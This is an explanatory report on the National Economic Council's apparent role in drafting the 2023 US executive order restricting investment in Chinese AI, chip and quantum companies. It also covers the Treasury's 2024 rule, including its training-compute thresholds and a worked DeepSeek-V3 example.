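# The National Economic Council and the 2023 US Order on Investment in Chinese AI

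## What the National Economic Council does and what the 2023 order says

The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House body that coordinates economic policy among federal departments. In *Executive Order 14105* (2023), President Joe Biden directed the Treasury Department to restrict US investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The Treasury's detailed rules took effect on 2 January 2025, and Congress gave the program its own statutory basis at the end of that year. There is little public record of what the NEC's staff did on the order, though one would expect them to have been involved because a limit on investment looks like economic policy. Some of the White House officials who handled such questions belonged to two staffs at once.

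### Why investment got a control of its own

Outbound investment is investment by US persons in foreign companies or projects, such as a venture capital fund's stake in a Beijing start-up or a manufacturer's new plant in Shanghai. For a long time the US government mostly left such deals alone. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, and an interagency body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), reviews some foreign purchases of US businesses. Neither power covers an American investor who puts money into a Chinese chip designer but exports nothing. *A New National Security Instrument*, a commentary by Emily Benson and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, called this gap a "conspicuous missing piece" in the government's powers.

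The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) traces the idea of regulating outbound investment to 2016. While writing the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS, lawmakers considered outbound provisions but diluted or dropped them, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead.

On the day Biden signed the order, a senior official told reporters that "China doesn't need our money" because it is a net exporter of capital (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order*, 2023). In the officials' account, Chinese firms lack know-how, which tends to come with particular kinds of investment. A venture capital firm introduces founders to experts and connects the companies in its portfolio with one another. Its backing also gives a young company standing, which makes it easier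 to raise more money. The order calls these "intangible benefits". The officials planned to exempt publicly traded shares because someone who buys stock on a Chinese exchange usually supplies only cash.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the size of its effect was poor. In a CSIS publication, Benson and Allen judged that few transactions would fall under the rules and that the US impact on Chinese AI development was minimal. They also cited an estimate, from a letter by the chairman of the House committee on China, that Chinese firms with military ties held over $200 billion of US capital, but said the lack of data made it nearly impossible to confirm. Partly for that reason, the program collects information as well as banning some transactions.

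### A council without regulatory power

President Bill Clinton set up the NEC on 25 January 1993, five days after he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 12835* (1993) lists eighteen members. The President chairs the council, and the other members are the Vice President, eight department secretaries (among them State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, the budget director, the US Trade Representative and four senior White House advisers, including the National Security Adviser. The list omits the Secretary of Defense, but the President may add officials. A staff does the daily work under the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, better known as the NEC director.

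Clinton gave the council four functions:

- to coordinate the making of economic policy, domestic and international;
- to coordinate economic advice to the President;
- to ensure that decisions and programs fit the President's goals, and that the government pursues those goals effectively;
- to monitor how departments carry out the President's economic agenda.

The NEC's role is procedural. Departments must coordinate economic policy through the council, but the White House order does not let it issue regulations or penalise companies. The Treasury Secretary remains "the senior economic official in the executive branch". A Treasury rule is therefore the Treasury's own, and readers cannot infer the NEC's opinion from it.

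The NEC also has no statute of its own. It was created by executive order, so a later president can abolish it. *The National Economic Council* (Bledsoe and Mayer, 2024) recounts that George W. Bush's incoming team almost did so in 2000, until Joshua Bolten, the incoming deputy chief of staff for policy, fought to keep it. Bledsoe and Mayer's account also shows that the council's influence comes from acting as an "honest broker" among the President's advisers. Robert Rubin, its first director, felt free to argue for his own views so long as he ran the process neutrally. If he and Robert Reich, the Labor Secretary, disagreed, Rubin would bring Reich to the briefing so that Clinton heard the other side from Reich himself. Keith Hennessey, a later director, described the job as working out which questions need a presidential decision and then getting the President good information, a wide range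 of options and his advisers' recommendations, "especially when they disagree". This work leaves little trace in public documents because the decision appears under the President's name and the regulation under a department's.

### How the two councils settle disputes

The National Security Council (NSC) has a firmer legal basis than the National Economic Council because Congress created it by statute in 1947. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) lists its statutory members as the President, the Vice President and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. People also use "NSC" to mean the staff under the National Security Adviser, or the committee process that staff runs. The Treasury Secretary sits on both councils.

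Most disagreements never reach the President. If two departments cannot agree on how broadly to define a technology, for example, officials of about assistant secretary rank first discuss it in an Interagency Policy Committee, chaired by a member of the NSC staff. If they fail to agree, the question can go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee of department heads, which the National Security Adviser chairs. Disagreements that remain unresolved go to the President.

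Clinton copied this design for the NEC. The White House's *Organization of the National Economic Council* (1993), a directive issued that March, gave the NEC its own principals, deputies and working groups. The NEC director chaired the principals, who were to "discuss and resolve issues not requiring the President's participation". One sentence makes the NEC the President's principal means of coordinating "national security policy", which is probably wording left over from the NSC's own directive. When an economic question touched international security, the National Security Adviser was to get notice of the principals' meeting and an invitation.

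A subject like investment in Chinese AI companies could plausibly go through either NEC or NSC committees, and Bledsoe and Mayer warn that the two councils can have disputes over who handles an issue. The choice matters because whoever chairs a committee usually shapes its agenda and papers.

Biden set his own rules for the NSC in National Security Memorandum 2, which he signed on 4 February 2021. The Congressional Research Service's membership tables list the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, who directs the NEC, as a "situational" attendee of both the NSC and its Principals Committee, meaning one who attends when the subject calls for it. The tables show no chairing role for the post under Biden. John Bellinger, a former NSC legal adviser, also distinguishes regular members from people who may attend "depending on the issue" (Bellinger (2021), *National Security Memorandum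 2*). Earlier presidents had given the post a larger role. Clinton made the NEC director a member of the NSC. George W. Bush invited the director to every NSC meeting and had the director chair the Principals Committee when the agenda item was mainly international economics. Barack Obama left that chairing role to the National Security Adviser's discretion, and Donald Trump restored it in April 2017.

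On paper this is a demotion, but it is easy to make too much of it. The Secretary of Commerce had the same situational status under Biden, and Commerce was one of the two departments that did most to shape the investment program. The White House also said it wanted domestic agencies in national security decisions more regularly, in a statement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for “Highest Standards of Transparency”* quotes. The memorandum settles who had a standing seat. It cannot tell us who was in the room when outbound investment came up. (A White House memorandum that Trump issued in January 2025 has since superseded it.)

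### One official, two staffs

Some White House officials are "dual-hatted", meaning they serve on both the NEC and NSC staffs. The practice is as old as the NEC. Under Clinton, according to Brookings (2016), the NEC's international staff reported to the heads of both councils. George W. Bush made the deputy for international economics explicitly dual-hatted, but the Center for American Progress found that in practice this deputy worked largely within the NSC, where the team had its offices.

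Peter Harrell was Senior Director for International Economics under Biden from January 2021 through 2022. He was appointed jointly to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, according to the biography in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Peter Harrell*. He represented the White House on CFIUS, the inbound counterpart of the later outbound investment program, and co-led Biden's work on supply chains. The biography does not list outbound investment among his tasks.

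Other biographies of Harrell describe the same job differently. ACAMS's *Peter Harrell*, a speaker page from an association of financial crime specialists, places him on the NEC, "dual-reporting" to the NSC. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Peter Harrell* puts him on the NSC staff and omits the NEC. USCIB, a business association that hosted him, used the word "dual-hatted". A writer who had only the Chamber's page would therefore credit all of Harrell's work to the NSC, while one using the ACAMS page might well credit the NEC.

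The same problem arises one level higher. Daleep Singh was deputy national security adviser for international economics and deputy director of the NEC at the same time, according to Bruegel's *Daleep Singh*. Mike Pyle, a deputy national security adviser in 2023, spoke of the work "we do in the NSC and the NEC" at an event moderated by Harrell, who had by then left government. The transcript, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of International Economic Policy* (2023), shows that Pyle was talking about aligning industrial subsidies with allies. When he turned to outbound investment, some weeks before Biden signed the order, he said that defining the technologies and the types of investment was what "we're hard at work doing right now", but he did not say which staff "we" meant.

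### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the order on 9 August 2023. Its main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In the White House text, Biden describes the threat as the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. He found that certain US investments risk worsening this threat. An annex lists China, along with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern. Trump continued the emergency in August 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Executive Order* page.

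The three sectors are semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. Biden left the technical definitions to the Treasury, which later used measures such as the computing power used to train an AI model. A company becomes a "covered foreign person" when it has the required tie to a country of concern and engages in an activity that the Treasury's regulations identify.

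Transactions with such companies fall into two classes. Notifiable transactions are legal, but the US investor must report them to the Treasury. They involve technologies that "may contribute to the threat". US persons may not make prohibited transactions, which involve technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a country of concern's capabilities. Biden left the Treasury to draw the line between the two classes, and some in Congress wanted broader restrictions.

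Unlike CFIUS, which examines deals one at a time, the outbound program has no case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investors must decide for themselves which class a deal belongs to. If they get it wrong, the Treasury can void a prohibited transaction or force a sale, pursue civil penalties, and refer possible crimes to the Attorney General. It can also exempt a deal in the national interest. None of this took effect when the order was signed, because the Treasury first had to take public comment and issue regulations.

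The White House order gives the Treasury Secretary the lead throughout. Commerce has the next largest role, as the Treasury must consult its secretary when writing the regulations, dealing with industry and analysing the reported transactions. The Treasury consults State on foreign policy, and works with State and Commerce to engage allies. It also consults Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence on a technology's implications for military or intelligence capabilities. At least once a year after the regulations take effect, the Treasury Secretary must send the President an assessment and any recommendations, including on whether to add sectors or countries. The Secretary submits this report "through the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs", also known as the National Security Adviser.

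### What the NEC's absence proves

The White House text does not mention the NEC. Section 9(g) defines the "relevant agencies" that the Treasury is to consult as appropriate. It lists six departments and the offices of four senior officials: the US Trade Representative, the National Cyber Director, the Director of National Intelligence and the President's science adviser. Three of these offices are part of the Executive Office of the President, so the NEC's closeness to the President does not by itself explain its omission. The Treasury Secretary may add any other "department, agency, or office", and so could include the NEC without a new order.

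The order therefore gives the NEC no role in running the program, and Biden chose the National Security Adviser, rather than the NEC director, as the channel for reports about it. The NEC's absence from the list in section 9(g) is weak evidence that it wasn't involved in the drafting. The list governs whom the Treasury consults after the signing, and it also omits the NSC, even though a speaker on the White House press call credited a colleague "over at the NSC" with driving many of the conversations with allies about the program.

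The call itself is somewhat better evidence. Its speakers named the NSC, the Treasury and Commerce but never the NEC, and one of them twice described the order as "a national security action, not an economic one". That fits a process under the National Security Adviser. But the phrase describes the order's purpose, not who wrote it. It was also a message to investors and Beijing, in a briefing where the speakers took care to deny that they wanted to decouple the two economies. The transcript does not name the speakers, so a reader cannot check whether the colleague at the NSC also held a post at the NEC.

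## How the White House drafted the order, 2021 to 2023

The order took just over two years to draft. Its public history rests mostly on speeches, one press call and news stories based on unnamed sources, which vary in reliability. Here, a claim is documented if it appears in an official text or someone made it on the record, reported if a journalist attributed it to unnamed people, and inferred if no source states it. Most claims about the Treasury and the NSC in this period are documented or reported, while those about the NEC are mostly inferred.

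### From a speech to a stalemate

Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, gave the first public sign of the order on 13 July 2021, when he told a technology summit that the administration was looking at US investment that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls". Velliet (2023) quotes these words from the White House text in *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology*. In *Sullivan*, a report for the trade publication Inside Trade, Fortnam (2021) interpreted the speech as a hint of new actions in the coming months.

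By early 2022 the White House had still not issued an order. Politico reported in *White House split delays plans for investment controls on China* that a disagreement inside the administration was holding it up. Sullivan and his staff wanted Biden to prohibit many American investments in Chinese technology firms and start-ups, so that US money would not help build tools for the Chinese military. Two industry officials said the Treasury and Commerce departments were resisting. The departments reportedly argued that new rules would sharply reduce new US business in China and put American firms at a disadvantage to European and Asian banks, which could keep investing. A senior administration official called talk of an impasse "inaccurate", since nobody had yet made a final decision.

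Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Politico that this line-up was "standard" and had been the same under Trump. He doubted the NSC could win. The Treasury would have to carry out any rules, and it had the expertise and what little data existed. One of the industry sources said Russia's invasion of Ukraine was also taking up much of Sullivan's and other security officials' time.

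The story opens by describing a split between White House "national security and economic officials". The only economic bodies Politico goes on to name are the Treasury and Commerce, which are departments outside the White House. The story is therefore evidence about those two departments but not about the NEC, even though the NEC is the White House's economic staff.

In September 2022 Peter Harrell, the jointly appointed official who ran international economics on Sullivan's staff, publicly described the plan. He wanted controls that were "narrowly focused", filled specific gaps in existing law and covered only sectors with clear security risks (Magnier, *Tight focus is key as US hones policy to curb outbound*). He also wanted to learn from Taiwan and South Korea, which already restricted investment in China. Later reporting put Harrell among the officials pushing for a tougher order. The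 two accounts are compatible, because everyone in this debate said "narrow", whichever side they were on. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, for example, promised "narrowly scoped" rules in July 2023 (VOA, 2023).

That same September, the news site Semafor reported that the order was a few weeks away. By December it expected a delay into 2023. Semafor's *China investment limits are dividing the Biden administration* said that the White House had drafted a plan and that the Treasury, a "key roadblock", was trying to narrow it. Paul Rosen, the assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, had been meeting executives in New York, Boston and other business centres. He heard from multinationals that depended on Chinese suppliers or customers, and from asset managers with money already in China. Firms including BlackRock, KKR and the venture firm Sequoia spoke with government officials. Sequoia's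 China arm had just raised a $9 billion fund, which had helped to spark the White House's concern. Semafor did not identify the White House staff who had written the draft.

### The reported narrowing

The most detailed account of the argument is Bade (2023), published in Politico on 27 February 2023. It draws on five people "on Capitol Hill and K Street", meaning congressional and lobbying circles, who knew of the White House discussions. In 2022, policymakers had considered a government board with power to block US deals in Chinese microchips, AI, quantum computing, clean energy and biotechnology. Biden now planned a much more limited order. It might still ban investment in advanced chips, but for AI and quantum deals it would mostly require investors to notify the government. It would probably exclude biotechnology and clean energy.

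Bade gave two causes. The administration had narrowed its approach at the request of the Treasury, which had spent months meeting US financial firms. The NSC's more aggressive approach had lost momentum when Harrell left in late 2022.

NSC spokesperson Saloni Sharma told Bade that "the premise of this story is false" and that it described the planned requirements inaccurately, but she did not say which requirements Politico had wrong. In April, an unnamed senior official told Bade that the administration had always wanted some prohibitions alongside notification, and that "nothing has really shifted since". *White House nears unprecedented action on U.S. investment in China* (Bade, 2023) reported the official's comments, but also described a clash between the NSC and the Treasury over which sectors to cover and whether the government should be able to block deals or only monitor them.

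Readers can check both the story and the denial against the signed order. On 9 August 2023, officials explained on a White House press call what they expected the program to ban and what investors would have to report.

| Subject | Bade's account, February 2023 | Officials' plan, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Possible ban for advanced chips | Ban for advanced chips, notification for less advanced ones |
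| Artificial intelligence | Mostly notification | Ban for systems designed for military or intelligence use, notification for some dual-use systems |
| Quantum technology | Mostly notification | Ban |
| Biotechnology and clean energy | Probably left out | Left out |
| Government review of single deals | Unlikely | None |

Bade was right about the sectors and the review board, partly right about AI, and wrong about quantum technology. He had warned that the order could still change and that officials were debating further prohibitions, so the plan may have changed after February. Sharma's denial was accurate on quantum technology. But the final order was much narrower than the ideas of 2022. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, also found it narrower than some had advocated.

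The Treasury may have caused the narrowing, since the outcome fits what the department reportedly wanted, but it would also fit other explanations, such as a wish to bring allies along. Yellen's support for limited controls is documented. She said in July that they should not have "a fundamental impact" on the climate for investing in China, according to VOA. But only people outside the administration have reported that the Treasury asked for the cuts. Scissors told The Wire China after the signing that the Treasury "did not want to do anything at the beginning". The lawyer Stephen Heifetz, who saw this attitude as a virtue, wrote in *Yellen Could Stop US Nativist Trajectory in Foreign Investment* that Yellen was nearly alone in official Washington in supporting outbound investment.

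The evidence that Commerce resisted is weaker. It comes mainly from the two industry officials' accounts in early 2022, although Velliet also describes both departments as traditionally reluctant to burden American companies. Bade's articles a year later mention only the Treasury as the NSC's opponent. By August 2023 Commerce was publicly defending the order and claiming a "critical role" in defining the technologies. Either the department had changed its position or the early reports overstated its opposition.

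### Allies, industry and the long delay

Sullivan explained the delay at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023. He said that China tied its big companies to its security apparatus, which made Chinese investment in the United States a "difficult conundrum", and that the administration faced the same question over outbound limits. Asked when the restrictions would come out, he answered "We'll see", according to Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023).

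Mike Pyle gave a fuller answer at the Carnegie Endowment that June. He said that much of the work in early 2023 had gone into reaching agreement with the European Union, the United Kingdom and the rest of the G7, and that the administration also wanted to consult industry on the technical definitions. His account is compatible with the reported fight between the NSC and the Treasury over which technologies to cover and how strictly, since officials may have been arguing about this while they worked on the definitions.

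Allies mattered because other foreign investors could replace Americans who left China. The United States supplied only about five percent of foreign investment there in 2021 and 2022, according to *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment*. In May 2023 the G7 leaders, at US urging, stated that controls on outbound investment could be important as a complement to those on exports and inbound investment. A month later the European Commission said it was examining its own measures and aimed to propose an initiative by the end of the year.

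Commerce and the Treasury consulted more than 175 industry stakeholders in the months before the signing, a speaker said on the White House call. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large US companies, thanked the administration for consulting industry. The Wire China reported that critics from both parties thought the administration had worked too closely with industry. It also wrote that "the White House" had consulted the stakeholders, although the speaker on the call had named the two departments. Bade wrote in April that Biden's "economic officials" had briefed industry groups. Both descriptions are too vague to show whether the NEC was at these meetings.

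Pressure from Congress also helped set the pace, along with the two councils and the departments. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the order as Biden's response to congressional activity.

### The NEC's directors and the officials it shared

None of these news accounts describes a separate NEC position, and neither do the known public remarks of the two people who directed it during the drafting.

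Brian Deese directed the National Economic Council from January 2021 to February 2023. In February 2022, around the time of the split that Politico described, an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked him whether the administration wanted businesses and investors "to simply get out of China". Deese talked about supply chains in his answer and gave no view on a ban. He said companies should ask whether they had counted the political, economic and climate risks of where they located, and that clearer disclosure would help investors (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Brian Deese*).

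The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a semiconductor subsidy law, links Deese more closely to limits on outbound investment. Belfer Center's *Brian Deese* describes him as a principal architect of Biden's economic agenda, including this law. As NEC director, he therefore helped bring about a statute that barred some subsidy recipients from investing in new chip plants in China. His role does not show that he wanted this condition. It applied only to companies that accepted federal money, so supporting the law did not commit him to a general ban.

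Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, succeeded him in February 2023. On 28 July, twelve days before the signing, she said that resilient supply chains meant "diversification, not decoupling from China". *Biden economic advisor*, a short item on the market news site investingLive, presented this as an attempt to soften the coming order, but the remarks it listed did not mention the order. Sullivan had said almost the same thing in April, so even if Brainard had the order in mind, her words would not show that the NEC's view differed from the NSC's.

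The officials who worked for both councils offer more promising evidence. Daleep Singh, a deputy in both, joined in February 2021 and was to report to both Sullivan and Deese, according to NDTV. He left in April 2022, as The American Bazaar later noted, so he was there for Sullivan's speech and the dispute of early 2022. An official with a seat in each council was therefore working on international economics while the idea took shape. It is reasonable, but only an inference, to think that he raised outbound investment with Deese.

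Pyle took over from Singh, at first on an acting basis, according to *U.S.'s Russia sanctions architect Singh departs as Ukraine war drags on*, a Reuters report reprinted by Lincoln Daily News. The American Academy in Berlin and Macro Advisory Partners' *Mike Pyle* both credit him with leading the NSC's initiatives on trade and investment, and both give only his national security title. When Singh returned to the job in early 2024, The American Bazaar, drawing on Axios, described it as a position that "reports to both the NSC and the National Economic Council", but nothing documents that Pyle held an NEC title.

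One rank down, Geoffrey Gertz was jointly appointed to both staffs as a director for international economics, and his portfolio covered emerging technology (Just Security's *Geoffrey Gertz*). That is close to the order's subject, but his biography doesn't connect him with the order. Christina Segal-Knowles later held Harrell's former post as senior director, and USGLC, a foreign policy advocacy coalition, lists her only at the NSC.

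The NEC therefore probably had some part in the drafting, at least through shared staff, but this evidence doesn't show which outcome it favoured. Harrell held a joint appointment, and Bade counted him as a driving force behind the tougher approach. He may have been acting entirely for Sullivan, so his role doesn't establish the NEC's position. It does weaken the guess that the NEC, as a fellow economic body, sided with the Treasury.

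### The call on signing day

The White House transcript of the press call omits the names of its three main speakers, but their remarks indicate where they worked. One spoke of what "we're going to do here at Treasury". Another described export controls as the work "we do here", which suggests Commerce. The Treasury speaker identified the third as a colleague at the NSC, who then referred to "I and the team here at the White House".

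By elimination, the official who opened the call and twice denied that the order was an economic action was probably from the NSC. If so, the statement most likely to persuade a reader that the NEC stood aside came from the NSC staff, who had the most obvious reason to present the order as a security measure.

The official's part in the G7 talks also fits Pyle, who was Biden's chief negotiator for the G7 and had described the same diplomacy at Carnegie. This too is an inference, but if the speaker was Pyle, the NSC's speaker on the call held a post that reportedly answered to the NEC as well, so his name alone would not show which council he was speaking for. The opening speaker said that "the White House, Treasury, and Commerce" had designed the program, which doesn't identify the council either, because both are part of the White House.

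Late in the White House transcript, one speaker credited Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Yellen, Biden and the National Security Adviser with telling investors early and often that the issue was a priority. The speaker did not include either of the NEC's directors, Deese and Brainard. This is fair evidence that they were not the public faces of the policy, but a director who only brokered between departments in private would also have been left out.

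## Which Chinese AI investments the Treasury's 2024 rule covers

Biden's order named artificial intelligence but left the Treasury to decide which AI companies it covered. This was harder than for the other two sectors, semiconductors and quantum computing. Chips have measurable physical features, so in August 2023 the Treasury could already propose a ban on investing in companies that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Quantum computers are easy to tell apart from other machines. AI is software, and the same model may be able to read medical scans and pick out vehicles in drone footage. Its developer may not know which use a customer intends.

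### From end use to computing power

The Treasury first considered defining the covered AI investments by end use, the purpose for which a company builds its software. On the day Biden signed the order, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) issued an advance notice seeking public comments before it drafted a rule. It wanted to cover AI with serious security uses but not companies that make only consumer or other civilian products. One option was to ban investment in developers of software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Investors would have had to report stakes in companies whose software was exclusively for cybersecurity, robot control, covert listening, facial recognition and a few similar uses. The Treasury was more tentative about AI than about chips or quantum technology, and discussed what it might do "if" it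 pursued an AI ban.

The word "exclusively" made the test narrow, since a developer with a real civilian product could argue that the test did not cover it. The Treasury suggested "primarily" as an alternative, which would have covered more companies but required investors to judge how much of a product's use was military.

In June 2024 the Treasury published a full draft that added a second kind of test, based on training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. Biden's October 2023 order on AI had used the same measure, and the Treasury later cited that order when explaining its choice. The draft gave three options for the notification threshold (10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations) and three for the ban (10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶). It also made the end-use tests easier to meet. The ban would now apply if a developer intended a system to serve a military purpose, even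 if the system also had civilian uses.

Several commenters asked the Treasury to set the threshold for the ban at 10²⁶ computational operations. They argued that this would single out the most dangerous systems and match the AI order, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. The Treasury chose 10²⁵. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), explains that officials looked at the number, nature and origin of existing models at each level. For notification, they chose the lowest option, 10²³, based on how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. Both thresholds therefore reflect the models that existed in 2024 rather than any measurement of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

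The Treasury credits the Commerce Department, other agencies and unnamed "U.S. Government subject-matter experts" with helping to set the technical thresholds. The rule's definition of "relevant agencies" repeats the list in Biden's order, which does not include the NEC. The rule also went through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews significant regulations. Such reviews usually give other White House offices a chance to comment, which suggests that the NEC may well have seen a draft.

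### The AI tests

The final rule (31 CFR Part 850) applies when a US person makes a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops certain AI systems. A company outside China counts as Chinese if Chinese persons own at least half of it. Covered investments include buying shares or convertible debt, forming a joint venture, building a new facility in China, and taking a stake in some foreign funds. Developing a system includes any stage before serial production, such as "substantive modification" of someone else's model.

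| Feature of the AI system or company | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed for such use | Designed exclusively for such use, or the company intends it for such use |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial attacks on a computer system) or control of robots | The company intends it for any of these | Not on this ground alone |
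| Training compute, any kind of data | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁴ operations |
| Developer is on certain US government lists | Not applicable | Any AI system that meets a test above |

A deal that meets any one test in the right-hand column is prohibited. The government lists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. If a developer is on it, an investment that would otherwise only be notifiable is prohibited.

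The hardest distinction to apply, as commenters complained, is between a system "designed" for military use and one designed "exclusively" for it. The Treasury kept both phrases. It told investors to look at who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it has customised the model and what data it used for training. Investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and the Treasury may treat those who failed to ask as if they had known the answer. In practice the distinction may matter less than it seems, because a company that designs a system for military use will usually also intend it to be used that way, and that intent is enough for a ban.

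The Treasury refused to exempt medical or automotive robots, saying it would lose sight of technology with military uses. It made one exception, for companies that adapt another developer's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. For example, a Chinese retailer could fine-tune an outside model to protect its own network without bringing its US investors under the rule. The exception does not cover military, intelligence or surveillance uses, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control.

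### What investors may still buy

The broadest exception is for securities publicly traded on any exchange in any country. An American may buy ordinary listed shares in a Chinese AI company without reporting the purchase, even if the company trained its models with more than 10²⁵ operations, though other US sanctions may still forbid it. In its June 2024 proposal, the Treasury said that such buyers rarely provide more than money, which is much the same reason Biden's officials had given.

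The rule also exempts:

- shares in US-registered index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds;
- a limited partner's commitment of up to $2 million to a pooled fund, or a larger one if the fund is contractually bound not to put the money into covered deals;
- a buyout of all the Chinese owners, if the company no longer falls under the rule afterwards;
- investments under a binding commitment that predates 2 January 2025;
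- shares or options that an employee receives as pay.

The exceptions for listed shares and funds do not apply if the investor gains rights that go beyond standard minority shareholder protections, such as the right to appoint a director. Some final terms were more generous to investors than the draft's. The June proposal would have protected only commitments made before Biden signed the order in August 2023, and one of its two options capped fund stakes at $1 million.

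### A worked example

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, days before the rule took effect. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate allows six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error:

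6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 33 times the notification threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. On compute alone, a covered investment in DeepSeek would require notification but would not be prohibited. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and lead to the wrong conclusion that the deal was illegal.

The same investment would be prohibited at any level of compute if DeepSeek intended the model for weapons targeting or military decision-making. This test depends on the developer's intention, so an army's decision to download a freely available model would not by itself trigger the ban, although an investor would have to ask whether the developer had expected it. The investment would also be prohibited if DeepSeek were on the Entity List or had trained another model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained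 with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but mainly on DNA or protein sequences, would exceed the lower threshold for biological models.

### Do Chinese AI companies need American investors?

In *Outbound Investment Controls*, an interview published days after the signing, Schneider and Hauser (2023) said "the key question" was whether US venture capital was indispensable. The most careful count of US investments in Chinese AI companies comes from a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. The study recorded 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies by investors worldwide between 2015 and 2021, and 167 US investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

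The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal with at least one US participant, including whatever Chinese and other investors put in. The Georgetown study could not determine how much came from Americans. The think tank Center for a New American Security was less careful. Its *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) stated that 243 US investors "funded" 474 Chinese AI companies with $40.29 billion through 760 deals between 2015 and 2023, which credits Americans with the whole sum. That sum is nearly the same as the Georgetown study's but covers almost twice as many deals, which is hard to reconcile.

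Chinese investors alone accounted for 92 percent of the deals without US investors and at least 71 percent of their value, which supports the Biden official who said that China did not need American money. The argument for restrictions therefore depends on what comes with the money, such as advice and introductions. The Georgetown figures give that argument some support, because 91 percent of the deals with US participants were at the venture capital stage, when a young company has most to gain from such help. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, an article about the study, calls American backing a "stamp of approval", but counting deals can't show how much better the companies did because of it.

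One commenter argued that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, and that the emergency powers law does not allow this. The Treasury replied that giving such access is not a covered transaction. This leaves a gap in the rule, because an American can coach a Chinese AI founder and make introductions for free, but may not do so as a shareholder if the founder's company falls under the ban. The Treasury would have to answer that people rarely give such help without a stake in the company, which is probably true of venture capitalists.

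### Would other investors replace them?

Commenters raised the old worry that investors from other countries would replace American ones, and one asked the Treasury to study it. The Treasury answered that several of the rule's effects were hard to quantify, and agreed that the program would work better if allies adopted similar controls. To encourage allies to do so, the Treasury may exempt some deals involving a country that addresses the same risks through its own measures.

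This objection is strong about cash but weaker about reputation and contacts, because a little-known fund may not be able to offer the same access as a famous Californian one. But both sides have little data, and the harm to American investors also looks small. The Treasury estimated that complying with its June 2024 proposal would directly cost all investors together between $2.8 million and $6.1 million a year. One commenter thought the real effect would be at least ten times greater, but gave no supporting data.

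### Does compute track military risk?

Compute is at best a rough guide to military risk. A large chatbot may have no military customers, while a program that steers a drone towards a target may take very little compute to train. The end-use tests are meant to cover such programs, but they work only if the investor can find out what a program is for. One commenter called the link between compute and biological risk inconclusive and wanted notification only for biological models. Another defended compute as easier to administer than the alternatives, despite its limits.

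Because investors classify their own deals under the program, the second commenter has the better argument. A developer's intentions are difficult to check from abroad, but an investor can ask for a compute figure and test it roughly, as in the DeepSeek example. The U.S. Department of the Treasury similarly noted that the thresholds sometimes make it unnecessary for investors to judge what a system was designed for.

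A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. As developers train larger models, more ordinary commercial products will cross it. Better training methods will also let other models reach the same ability with less compute and stay below it. The Treasury expected to revise the numbers and promised periodic reviews. It also considered a test for the computing clusters on which companies train advanced models, but put it off.

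### Notifications and the Manus inquiry

In October 2026, when it proposed to replace these tests, the Treasury gave the first figures on the program. It had received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The total covers semiconductors and AI together, so the number of AI deals is unknown.

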